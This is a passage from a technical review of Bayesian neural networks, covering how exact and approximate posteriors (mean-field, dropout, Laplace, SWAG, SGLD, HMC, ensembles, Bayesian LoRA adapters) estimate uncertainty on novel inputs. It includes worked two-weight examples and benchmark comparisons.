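| 100 | 0.12 | 2.12 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.30 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.030 | 21 |

Both uncertainties shrink toward zero, but the novel input remains about twenty times as uncertain as the familiar one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so detection by this variance would not get worse. In the limit, n times the variance becomes a squared distance in feature space, measured relative to the spread of the familiar data. Like other feature distances, it cannot detect an aeroplane whose features match those of a cat.

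The result is different if the score mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the function's value at the novel input is a logit with mean 2. With the standard deviations in the table, the averaged probability is 0.77 after 100 training points. After 10,000 it is 0.88, which matches a single network's probability to two decimals. Li and colleagues plotted the largest averaged class probability, which behaves this way. Their experiment therefore shows that averaging changes predictions less as data accumulate, but not that the remaining disagreement between samples has stopped carrying information about novelty.

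*Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) gives some evidence that a model's variance can still carry information about whether an input is novel. Variances computed from the exact formula for a last-layer posterior separated shifted inputs from familiar ones with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.91 and 0.95. A version with adjustable variances fit the familiar data better, but its AUROCs fell to between 0.58 and 0.74.

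The posterior over a whole network's weights may never contract to a point, even with unlimited data. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that spare neurons leave the weights uncertain. Two neurons with the same input weights, for example, can split one neuron's output weight in any proportion without changing the function. Weight uncertainty helps detect a novel input only if it makes the function's value at that input uncertain. The uncertainty from spare neurons doesn't, because all those weight settings give the same output for the aeroplane.

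Practical approximations can lose that uncertainty even when the exact posterior keeps it. In an experiment by Young, ensembles of eight small networks trained on many versions of the hidden-bit problem, with noisy labels. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout. The ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because every network learned to predict about 50 per cent. Samples from the true posterior would each have predicted either 10 or 90 per cent. Networks are usually trained on a single dataset rather than across many problems, so the size of the drop may not carry over.

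A related problem is that epistemic uncertainty can fall as networks grow. Kirsch (2024) found this in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, and suggests that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Averages vary less than their parts, so the predictions of a few large networks would differ less than those of a few small ones. Kirsch recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting large models into varied sub-models.

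### Errors that disagreement does not include

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty may also be too low on familiar inputs. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the labels have little noise, and slowly on the right, where they have more. On the left, the networks all smoothed over the oscillations. The ensemble's estimates there were high for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic uncertainty, when the reverse was true.

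This happens because each network estimates the noise from its own errors. If every network predicts 0 where the true value is 0.5, and the true noise variance is 0.01, the estimated noise variance will be about 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26. The networks agree, so the epistemic estimate is zero. Jiménez and colleagues also compared a ten-network ensemble with 200 networks trained on 20 separate datasets. They found that the ensemble, whose members had different random starts but the same training data, understated the variance, and they recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. An exact posterior is not meant to reproduce variation across hypothetical datasets, so this second comparison is a weaker objection to Bayesian inference than the first.

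Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, made it possible to check such estimates against a known answer. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated new targets from a known prior over functions, which let them work out the correct posterior. For squared error, their main measure of epistemic uncertainty at an input is

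variance of the correct posterior + (correct posterior mean − model's prediction)²

The second term measures error due to a wrong prior or poor training. For 17 methods tested across 312 tasks, the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. All 17 tracked the first term better than the sum of the two, as one would expect if they miss bias.

Wizgall and colleagues then tested whether good estimates of epistemic uncertainty also detect novel inputs. They trained the methods on white wines and used red wines as the novel data. Red wines are chemically far from white ones, and the methods that had estimated epistemic uncertainty best also detected the red wines best. But when the test included only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the two methods with the best estimates had AUROCs of 0.547 and 0.534, below the deep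 ensemble's 0.666. The uncertainty estimates mostly failed to distinguish these wines, although the measurements were enough for a classifier trained on both colours to reach 0.954.

### Ranking errors instead

Even if Bayesian uncertainty is a poor novelty detector, there is a firmer basis for using it to decide when to trust a prediction. Paplhám and colleagues define regret as how much a model's expected loss at an input exceeds that of the best possible prediction. For an exact Bayesian model with the usual log loss, mutual information equals the expected regret under the posterior.

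To measure actual regret, they used images that many people had labelled, including 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with about 50 labels each. They ranked 14 methods by how well their epistemic uncertainty identified high regret, and again by how well it detected novelty. On CIFAR-10, the regret ranking had a correlation of 0.18 with the novelty ranking for near novel inputs and 0.04 for far ones. Its correlation with a third ranking, for how well the methods avoided errors by declining to predict, was 0.96. On a set of face images used for age estimation, the three correlations were 0.64, 0.47 and 0.92.

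So a method can be good at identifying its likely errors and bad at detecting novelty. However, Paplhám and colleagues measured regret only on familiar kinds of image. If the classifier of cats and dogs also receives aeroplanes, every label it gives them is wrong, so a score that ranks errors well would have to place the aeroplanes among the most likely errors. The defence works better for a car in snow, where the classifier should be confident if its label is correct.

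### Why not model the inputs directly?

If novelty depends on where an input came from, the best score for detecting it depends on both the density of familiar inputs, p(x), and the density of novel ones, p(x | novel), which is unknown. Flagging inputs where p(x) is low, an alternative to using label uncertainty, takes only the first into account. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel ones follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same variance. The correct density model flags inputs far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, with its centre moved far to the left, in effect flags large values of x and has an AUROC of 0.921. If the novel inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.079, so it helps only if one knows where the novel inputs lie.

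The same conflict appeared with real images. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a network's ImageNet features, and when they deliberately worsened the fit by simplifying the covariance, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A diffusion model trained to generate ImageNet pictures detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately despite having seen none in training.

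Aldomà and colleagues still recommend modelling p(x) alongside p(y | x), so that a system can assign a high probability to a label and a low density to the input, or the reverse. This separates the two questions, but someone must decide which differences between inputs matter. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and an accurate density model makes every dog look more novel than any cat. A model of the two broad categories would be more useful for detecting other animals, but useless for detecting unknown breeds.

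## How approximation methods change predictions on novel inputs

Most published results on novel inputs come from approximations to the weight posterior. When a network that uses one is overconfident on a novel input, the cause could be the posterior or the approximation. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt et al., 2019) distinguishes two ways an approximation method can fail. Either none of the distributions it can produce resembles the posterior, or at least one does but the method selects one that doesn't. In both cases, the paper judges resemblance by the predictions, not by the weights.

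The linear model with two weights is a useful test of approximation methods because its exact posterior is known. In the earlier example, x₂ equals x₁ at all 100 training points, so the posterior over w₁ − w₂ is the same as the prior. The function's exact posterior standard deviation is 0.10 at the familiar input (1, 1) and 1.41 at the novel input (1, −1), about 14 times as large.

### Treating the weights as independent

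Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w). In the mean-field version, q gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training maximises the evidence lower bound:

average of log p(D | w) over q − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term increases as q fits the labels better. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for departing from the prior. Maximising the bound brings q as close as possible to the posterior in the same kind of divergence.

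*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* describes the usual algorithm, Bayes by Backprop. At each training step, the algorithm draws ε from a standard Gaussian separately for each weight, sets the weight to μ + σε, estimates the bound, and adjusts μ and σ along the gradient. Each prediction is the average output of several complete networks drawn from q.

This method discards the correlations between weights. In the two-weight model, the exact posterior allows w₁ to be large as long as w₂ is small. An independent Gaussian cannot represent this dependence, and the best one gives each weight a variance of 1/101. The function's standard deviation is then 0.14 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the model is no more uncertain about the second input than the first.

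Monte Carlo dropout, as described earlier, leaves dropout on at prediction time and averages several passes. The only networks in this distribution are copies of the trained one with some neurons removed. If dropout removes each input of the two-weight model with probability p, the variance of the output is

p(1 − p)(w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂²)

The squares remove the signs, so (1, 1) and (1, −1) again get the same uncertainty. Foong and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that in linear models with a fixed dropout rate and weight decay, this uncertainty does not shrink as the dataset grows.

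### Building a spread around a trained network

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP solution. Its covariance is H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the regularised loss at that solution, so the Gaussian is wide in directions where the loss is nearly flat. In the two-weight model, the posterior is exactly Gaussian, so the full Laplace approximation reproduces it.

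Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025), in *Walking on the Fiber*, list three difficulties with using the Laplace approximation in deep networks. Its Gaussian reflects only the curvature at one point in weight space. The Hessian is too large to compute and invert (with ten million weights it has 10¹⁴ entries). The Hessian is also often not positive definite, in which case it does not define a valid Gaussian. They instead move copies of the trained network in random directions through weight space, restoring the fit with a few gradient steps after each move. In a one-dimensional example, the networks' predictions diverge in a gap between data points.

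Two common versions of the Laplace approximation require less computation. A diagonal version keeps only the diagonal of H. In the two-weight model, this gives each weight a variance of 1/101 and loses the signal, as mean-field inference does. A last-layer version fixes all the earlier weights and fits a Gaussian to the final layer. This is enough for the bounds on ReLU confidence discussed earlier, but it discards all uncertainty about the features, so it cannot flag a teapot whose features match a cat's.

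SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging Gaussian, uses the path of training instead of the curvature. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, describe the steps. One continues gradient descent from a trained network at a constant learning rate and records the weights after every epoch, or pass through the data. The Gaussian's mean is the average of the recorded weights. Its covariance is

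½ (Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank)

where Σ_diag contains each weight's variance along the path, and Σ_low-rank is the covariance of the last few recorded settings.

SWAG uses the noise in gradient descent as a substitute for posterior uncertainty. In the two-weight model, the gradient from each training point changes both weights equally, so this noise never changes w₁ − w₂, and weight decay shrinks that difference to zero. Only the diagonal part of the covariance therefore contributes spread at (1, −1). The standard deviation at this novel input is 0.58 times the value at the familiar input (1, 1).

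### Adding noise, or starting again

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds the missing noise. Each step estimates the gradient of the log posterior from a small batch of data, moves the weights by ε/2 times that gradient, and adds Gaussian noise of variance ε to every weight. The weights recorded during the run serve as posterior samples. The noise also moves the weights in directions that the data do not constrain, where only the prior limits them. With small steps and a long enough run, SGLD therefore recovers the 14-fold difference. Short runs may explore only a small part of the posterior, and large steps distort the distribution of the samples.

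A deep ensemble approximates the posterior with equally weighted point masses at K separate MAP solutions. The two-weight model with weight decay has only one MAP solution, so all the members converge to it and make the same prediction on every input. Without weight decay, training leaves w₁ − w₂ at its starting value. If the starting weights are drawn from the prior, the ensemble's standard deviation at (1, −1) is then 1.41, the correct value, but this spread comes from the initialisation, not from inference.

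| Method | What it discards | Standard deviation at (1, −1) relative to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | Nothing | 14 |
| Mean-field inference | Correlations between weights | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | All but thinned copies of one network | 1 |
| Laplace, full | Everything except curvature at one solution | 14 |
| Laplace, diagonal | Correlations as well | 1 |
| SWAG | Most variation that gradient noise does not produce | 0.58 |
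| SGLD, small steps and long run | Nothing in the limit | 14 |
| Deep ensemble, weight decay | Spread around each solution | No spread at either |

The example favors the full Laplace approximation and puts deep ensembles at a disadvantage because its posterior has a single peak. A real network's posterior has many peaks, and among the methods in the table that need little compute, only deep ensembles are designed to reach several of them.

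### Why confidence at two clusters forces confidence between them

Foong and colleagues proved that Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field Gaussian approximations have a similar limitation in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the training data form two well-separated clusters, the network should ideally be confident at both clusters and uncertain in the gap. Monte Carlo dropout cannot produce that pattern anywhere, and mean-field Gaussians cannot produce it along certain lines. The limitation applies to every distribution of these two kinds, so a better optimiser or a different prior doesn't help.

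The output of such a network is

f(x) = w₁ψ(a₁(x)) + … + w_Iψ(a_I(x)) + b

where aᵢ(x) is the input to the i-th hidden neuron and ψ is the ReLU function. In the usual form of dropout for these networks, the first layer is fixed and the output weights are independent, so the variances simply add:

Var f(x) = Var(w₁) ψ(a₁(x))² + … + Var(w_I) ψ(a_I(x))² + Var(b)

Each aᵢ is a linear function of x plus a constant. Its squared ReLU is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, which makes it convex. A sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is also convex, so the variance anywhere on the line segment between two points cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points.

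Mean-field inference also makes the first layer random, which adds a second term to the variance:

E[w₁]² Var(ψ(a₁(x))) + … + E[w_I]² Var(ψ(a_I(x)))

This term need not be convex, but Foong and colleagues show that the total still obeys a bound. If the line between p and q passes through the origin, then at any point r on it that is closer to the origin than both,

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

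The same holds for lines that cross one of the coordinate planes at a right angle.

In the earlier example of an infinitely wide ReLU network with training points at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the exact posterior standard deviation was 0.14 at each point and 0.60 at the origin. If a mean-field approximation matches the 0.14 at both points, its standard deviation at the origin cannot exceed 0.20. Under the same condition, the limit for dropout is 0.14.

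Correlated weights can avoid the limit because their contributions can cancel. For example, suppose three hidden neurons output ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), and their output weights are u, −2u and u. Their weighted sum is a tent with height u at x = 0 that falls to zero at x = −1 and x = 1. If u has variance 1, the function's variance is 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = −1 and x = 1. If the three weights keep the same variances but are independent, the function's variance is 0 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 1. To have low variance at x = 1, a mean-field distribution has to reduce the variances of the first two weights, which also reduces the uncertainty at x = 0.

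Foong and colleagues then trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in a plane. Mean-field inference and dropout gave predictions that were as confident between the clusters as at them. Predictions from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, their reference for the true posterior, and from the corresponding Gaussian process were much more uncertain in the gap. In this case, the overconfidence came from the approximation rather than the model.

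The theorem matters most when inputs have few dimensions. A new photograph rarely lies on a line between two training photographs, and the theorem doesn't limit the uncertainty beyond the clusters of training data.

### What depth changes

In principle, networks with two hidden layers do not have this limit. Foong and colleagues prove that their mean-field and dropout distributions can match any continuous mean and variance functions over a bounded region. For mean-field inference, the construction makes the first layers almost deterministic. One neuron in the second hidden layer represents the desired mean, and another represents the desired standard deviation. The second neuron's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1.

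Adding a layer to the two-weight model has the same effect. Suppose one hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂, both with nearly fixed weights, and the output weights are independent. If the output weight on the second unit has variance 0.5, the output's standard deviation at (1, −1) is 1.41, as in the exact posterior.

But training may not find such a solution. Under a standard Gaussian prior, keeping one weight at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 4.6 nats to the divergence term, and the restored uncertainty at (1, −1) doesn't improve the fit at any training point. In experiments, Foong and colleagues found that deeper networks trained with mean-field inference or dropout were still often overconfident by a factor of about ten between clusters. Even when they started training from a distribution with the right uncertainty in the gap, maximising the bound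 removed that uncertainty, so the objective causes at least part of the problem.

They also measured a practical consequence, using 14-dimensional data about ship propulsion. Starting from five labelled points, they repeatedly labelled the point with the highest predictive variance, 50 times in all, and compared the final error with that from labelling random points. With one hidden layer, selecting by variance instead of at random reduced the Gaussian process's error from 0.12 to 0.04 but raised the mean-field network's from 0.15 to 0.94, close to the error of about 1 from always predicting the average. The mean-field network's selections had missed whole clusters near the centre of the data. With four hidden layers, its error was about the same as with random selection (0.31 against 0.32).

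Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, are more optimistic about depth. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the weights of networks with about 1,000 parameters, then fitted two Gaussians to a single peak of the posterior, one with correlations between weights and one without. Ignoring correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but barely changed it in deep ones. They also compared published ImageNet results for SWAG with and without its low-rank part. For one large network, accuracy was 78.6 per cent either way, but the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.020 with the low-rank part and 0.046 without it.

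These large-scale comparisons used familiar test images, so they are weak evidence about novel ones. In the two-weight model, the exact and mean-field standard deviations at the familiar input are 0.10 and 0.14, a difference that few benchmarks would detect. At the novel input, the exact standard deviation is 1.41, while the mean-field one is still 0.14.

Farquhar (2022) gives some more direct evidence in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*. A mean-field network with one layer showed little uncertainty between clusters, while one with three layers showed a good deal, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This conflicts with the finding that depth did not help, but the two sets of experiments used different priors and training. Farquhar argues more broadly that an approximation can't be judged without considering the architecture, the data, the optimiser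 and the decision at stake. In large networks, for example, mean-field training has the separate problem of noisy gradient estimates, because nearly all samples from a Gaussian with a million independent weights lie about 1,000 standard deviations from its mean.

### Why a cruder approximation can be sturdier

More accurate inference can make predictions under covariate shift worse, so approximation is not the only problem. Izmailov and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 images with the strongest pixelation, a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was 44 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for a single MAP solution. On clean images, the sampled network was more accurate by over 5 percentage points.

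When the weights attached to a pixel keep their prior, noise in that pixel adds random signals to the posterior samples. It has no effect on the MAP solution, which sets those weights to zero. In a test by Izmailov and colleagues on handwritten digits, noise in the directions where the training images vary least made the posterior average much less accurate but barely affected the MAP solution. The two were about equally robust to noise in the directions of greatest variation.

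A deep ensemble averages MAP solutions, so it has the same protection. SWAG samples weights from an optimiser's path near a MAP solution, and dropout modifies the training of a MAP solution. Mean-field inference also does well under covariate shift, and the two-weight model suggests one reason. Mean-field inference ignores correlations, which reduces the variance of w₁ − w₂ from 2 to about 0.02, so noise that breaks the relation x₁ = x₂ has much less effect. It does not give this protection for a border pixel that is always black. The weight on that pixel affects only the divergence term, so its optimal distribution is the prior.

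A good score under covariate shift is not evidence of faithful inference, because a method can score well by discarding the very uncertainty that the posterior would have. That uncertainty makes the network respond randomly to unfamiliar directions in the input, so a noisy image of a cat becomes hard to label. But the same random response could help flag an input that is not a cat at all, and a method that discards the uncertainty loses this possible benefit.

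### Width, depth and the size of ensembles

More recent comparisons don't rank the methods consistently. Sheinkman and Wade trained networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units on 500 noisy points from an oscillating curve. Mean-field networks with sigmoid activations stopped fitting the data at 1,000 units and returned to their prior. This agrees with a theorem they cite, that the best mean-field approximation does not depend on the data in very wide networks with such activations. The network is then as uncertain about familiar inputs as about novel ones. ReLU networks did not return to their prior.

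In the test on the held-out ends of the curve, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with ReLU predicted more accurately than any mean-field network, but its intervals were far too narrow. Mean-field inference with ReLU gave better uncertainty estimates as width increased. These findings do not necessarily contradict Foong and colleagues' result, because the theorem about clusters limits uncertainty between data, while this test measured it beyond the data. Sheinkman and Wade's sampler also may not have explored the posterior well. Going from one layer to six multiplied its running time by more than 15 with ReLU and more than 30 with sigmoid activations.

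Jordahn and colleagues asked whether a deep ensemble improves if each member has its own local posterior. They trained each architecture 30 times on two image collections, a set of film-review sentences and a set of molecules. Around each solution, they then fitted SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, or a more flexible version of that Laplace approximation. The table ranks three of the five methods they compared by the average log probability of the correct answer on familiar test data, where 1 is best.

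| Members in the ensemble | Plain ensemble | With SWAG | With last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

On familiar data, a local posterior improved a single network a lot, but among ensembles of ten or more networks, the plain ensemble ranked first. On novel data, ensembles with local posteriors did slightly better than plain ones, though they often fit familiar data worse. The novel inputs were images of house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs for the CIFAR-10 classifiers, sentences from financial news for the film-review model, and molecules from a different chemical database for the molecule model.

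A plausible explanation is that the extra spread lowers confidence on all inputs. This helps on novel inputs and on familiar ones that a single network gets confidently wrong, but a large ensemble already corrects much of its members' overconfidence. Jordahn and colleagues tuned the width of the local posteriors for single networks on familiar validation data, and the best width for an ensemble of 20 may well be smaller.

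### Cheaper ways to get correlated or diverse networks

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* restores some of the correlations that mean-field inference discards. It writes each weight matrix as W = ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns, and gives the entries of A and B independent Gaussians. Two weights in the same row of W share entries of A, so they vary together. For a 512 × 512 matrix, ordinary mean-field inference needs a total of 524,288 means and standard deviations, while the factorized version with r = 16 needs 32,768.

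In the paper's experiments, this method detected novel inputs substantially better than full mean-field inference did. It used up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five networks, though the ensembles sometimes fitted familiar data better. Correlation may explain the improvement in detection, but restricting W to rank r also changes which functions the network can express, so the method differs from full mean-field inference in its model as well as its approximation.

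*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) builds an ensemble from one trained network by using its redundant weights. The method randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer by least squares so that its outputs on a set of familiar inputs stay close to the originals. Repeating this with new random changes gives networks whose predictions are nearly the same on familiar inputs but may differ on others.

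A single neuron illustrates when the original and corrected networks disagree. Suppose it outputs ReLU(x), all the familiar inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the random change adds 0.3 to its bias. The next layer can correct this exactly on these inputs by subtracting 0.3. At x = −5, the original neuron outputs 0, while the corrected one gives 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. At x = 100, both give 100, even though 100 is much farther from the data than −5.

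Quint proves a general version of this. Ensemble members disagree only where the effect of the change can't be predicted from its effects on familiar inputs, so they can still disagree little on a novel input. Quint reports a good balance between performance on familiar and novel inputs for simulated robots and CIFAR-10, and applies the method to an image model with 86.6 million weights. Building and storing the ensemble takes much less compute and storage than training separate networks, but prediction still requires running every member.

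The benchmark in *probly* tested many uncertainty methods on the same ImageNet classifier architecture. The novel images closer to the training data came from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the more distant ones from iNaturalist and Textures. On the more distant images, deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single network, as did CreRL, a method that predicts a set of probability distributions instead of one. On a second task, declining to label familiar images that the classifier was likely to get wrong, the single network was hard to beat. The advantage of ensembles therefore depended on the task. The benchmark did not measure how closely any method matched the posterior.

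### Bayesian adapters in language models

Fitting a distribution to every weight of a large language model is rarely practical, so most recent work fits one only to a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction BA, where A and B are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer with rank 8, the correction has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. A Bayesian adapter puts a distribution over the correction only, so its epistemic uncertainty reflects what the fine-tuning data left undetermined and includes no uncertainty about the pretrained weights.

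*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares several such methods on language models that also accept images. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around a trained adapter using the curvature of the loss. BLoB applies mean-field inference to the adapter's matrix A. ScalaBL inserts a vector of r random numbers between B and A, where r is the adapter's rank, so a rank-8 adapter has only eight variances per layer. Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) adds as much noise to a finished adapter as it can while keeping performance on familiar data within a tolerance set by the designer, so that tolerance determines how uncertain the model is on novel inputs. The comparison also includes dropout and ensembles of ten adapters.

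Earlier studies often fine-tuned a model on one set of quiz questions and treated another set as novel. Samplawski and colleagues consider this a poor test because accuracy depends mostly on pretraining. On one common set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent. They instead fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions about medical scans, then added increasing amounts of noise to the test images. The noise is a covariate shift because it changes the images but not the correct answers.

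Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary adapters still had low predictive entropy on the questions they got wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy. But temperature scaling was competitive with them. It divides a single model's logits by a constant chosen on validation data. It has no posterior samples, so its mutual information is always zero. The higher entropy of the Bayesian adapters is therefore not evidence that their samples disagreed because of the noise. The test also covered only wrong answers, so a method that lowered confidence on every image would do well.

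In a separate experiment on common-sense questions, the Bayesian adapters gave better uncertainty estimates when the training set was small, but the differences between all the methods shrank as it grew. The sampling methods needed ten passes through the whole model for each answer.

In *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026), the amount of noise in the adapter depends on the input. In predicting an electronic property of porous crystals, BaLoRA's uncertainty estimates tracked the size of the errors better than those from an ensemble of ordinary adapters. This is evidence that the method can rank predictions by their likely error, but it doesn't show whether the method can detect novel inputs.

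Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, puts the uncertainty in the router of a language model with 3 billion parameters. Many of the model's layers contain small sub-networks called experts, and a router scores them for each word fragment and activates only the highest-scoring few. Li compared distributions over the router's weights, its scores and its final selection, and reports better detection of out-of-distribution inputs than with an ordinary router. The experts stay fixed, so uncertainty about which ones to use does not reveal a mistake that all of them would make on an unfamiliar input.

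## What near-exact sampling of the posterior shows

If approximation were the main reason Bayesian networks do badly on novel inputs, a sufficiently accurate sampler would solve the problem. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, came close to testing this by applying Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to classifiers of a practical design. Their Bayesian network detected novel images slightly better than a deep ensemble, but it was no more accurate than a single ordinary network on corrupted versions of familiar images.

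### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

HMC treats a weight setting as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is −log p(w | D), so probable settings lie in the valleys. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a random momentum m, with one independent standard Gaussian value per weight.
2. Move the particle by a "leapfrog" step of size Δ. This adds Δ/2 times the gradient of log p(w | D) to the momentum, then adds Δ times the momentum to the weights, then adds Δ/2 times the new gradient to the momentum.
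3. Repeat the leapfrog step a fixed number of times, then compute how much the energy, −log p(w | D) + ‖m‖²/2, has changed since the start.
4. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(−change in energy)). Otherwise keep the old weights and count them again as a sample.

If the particle moved smoothly, its energy would stay constant and HMC would accept every move. Simulating the motion in finite steps introduces small errors, which the accept-or-reject test in the fourth step corrects. HMC can run without knowing the constant p(D), because it uses only gradients and differences of log p(w | D).

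The distance that the particle travels determines how much one sample resembles the next. Suppose a weight's posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation α. The particle then swings back and forth like a pendulum:

w(t) = w₀ cos(t/α) + αm sin(t/α)

At t = πα/2 the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the weight equals αm, a new draw from the Gaussian that does not depend on the starting value w₀. Izmailov and colleagues used this trajectory length, with α set to the prior's standard deviation, because most weights in a large network keep roughly their prior spread. For a weight attached to a border pixel that is always black, the posterior equals the prior, so each accepted iteration replaces the weight with an almost perfect new draw.

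### Detecting novel images

The main experiment used a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, and 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each iteration took 70,248 leapfrog steps, each of which needed the gradient over the whole training set. One iteration took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 iterations of each and kept the next 240, which gave 720 networks. This was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network and 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50.

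On ordinary test images, HMC was 89.6 per cent accurate, the deep ensemble 88.5 per cent and a single network 83.4 per cent. Izmailov and colleagues used the largest averaged class probability as the score for detecting novel images. The table gives the AUROCs, along with those of two specialised detectors. ODIN adjusts the class probabilities of a single network, and the Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

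| Novel images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC's AUROC was higher than the deep ensemble's by 0.004 on CIFAR-100 and 0.028 on house numbers, but HMC used more than 2,000 times the computation. Both specialised methods did far better than HMC on house numbers. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments had an AUROC of 0.958 on house numbers, also well above HMC's. That classifier and the HMC network differed in architecture and training, and those choices may matter more for detection than the quality of the inference.

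The score mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty, so these results don't show how well disagreement between the samples would have worked alone. The HMC samples also disagreed on some familiar images. For several CIFAR-10 test photographs, some samples gave the correct label a probability near 1 and others near 0. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, but such disagreement makes familiar images harder to tell from novel ones.

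Izmailov and colleagues also found that performance depended little on the weight prior. On film reviews, Gaussian, mixture and logistic priors gave accuracies of 86.6, 86.3 and 86.9 per cent. They concluded that the architecture affects the prior over functions more than the weight prior does. These comparisons used test data similar to the training data, where the labels constrain the predictions, so they do not contradict D'Angelo and Henning's finding that two weight priors can fit the data equally well and give very different uncertainty elsewhere.

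### Losing accuracy under corruption

CIFAR-10-C is a set of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions at five intensities. The next table gives accuracy on the clean images and average accuracy over 16 corruptions at all five intensities.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |
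| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |

HMC lost the most accuracy. On the strongest pixelation, it was 44 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for a MAP solution. Mean-field inference was more than four points better than HMC on corrupted images. On clean images, its predictions were further from HMC's than those of any other Bayesian method compared. Izmailov and colleagues therefore suggest that doing well on corrupted data may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

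They reproduced the effect with a small fully connected network on MNIST. On test digits with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3, an ordinary network was still nearly 60 per cent accurate, but a single HMC sample was only about 20 per cent accurate. An individual posterior sample fits even the training data less well than an optimised network does. Averaging many samples makes up for this on clean digits but not on noisy ones.

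In the follow-up study, which contains the proof that unconstrained weights keep their prior, Izmailov and colleagues tested more kinds of shift. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared HMC with a MAP solution and an ensemble of ten. On MNIST digits with fog or altered brightness, a convolutional Bayesian network with a heavy-tailed Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90 per cent accuracy. HMC was most competitive on sheared, scaled, rotated or shifted digits. On CIFAR-10, noise was the most harmful corruption.

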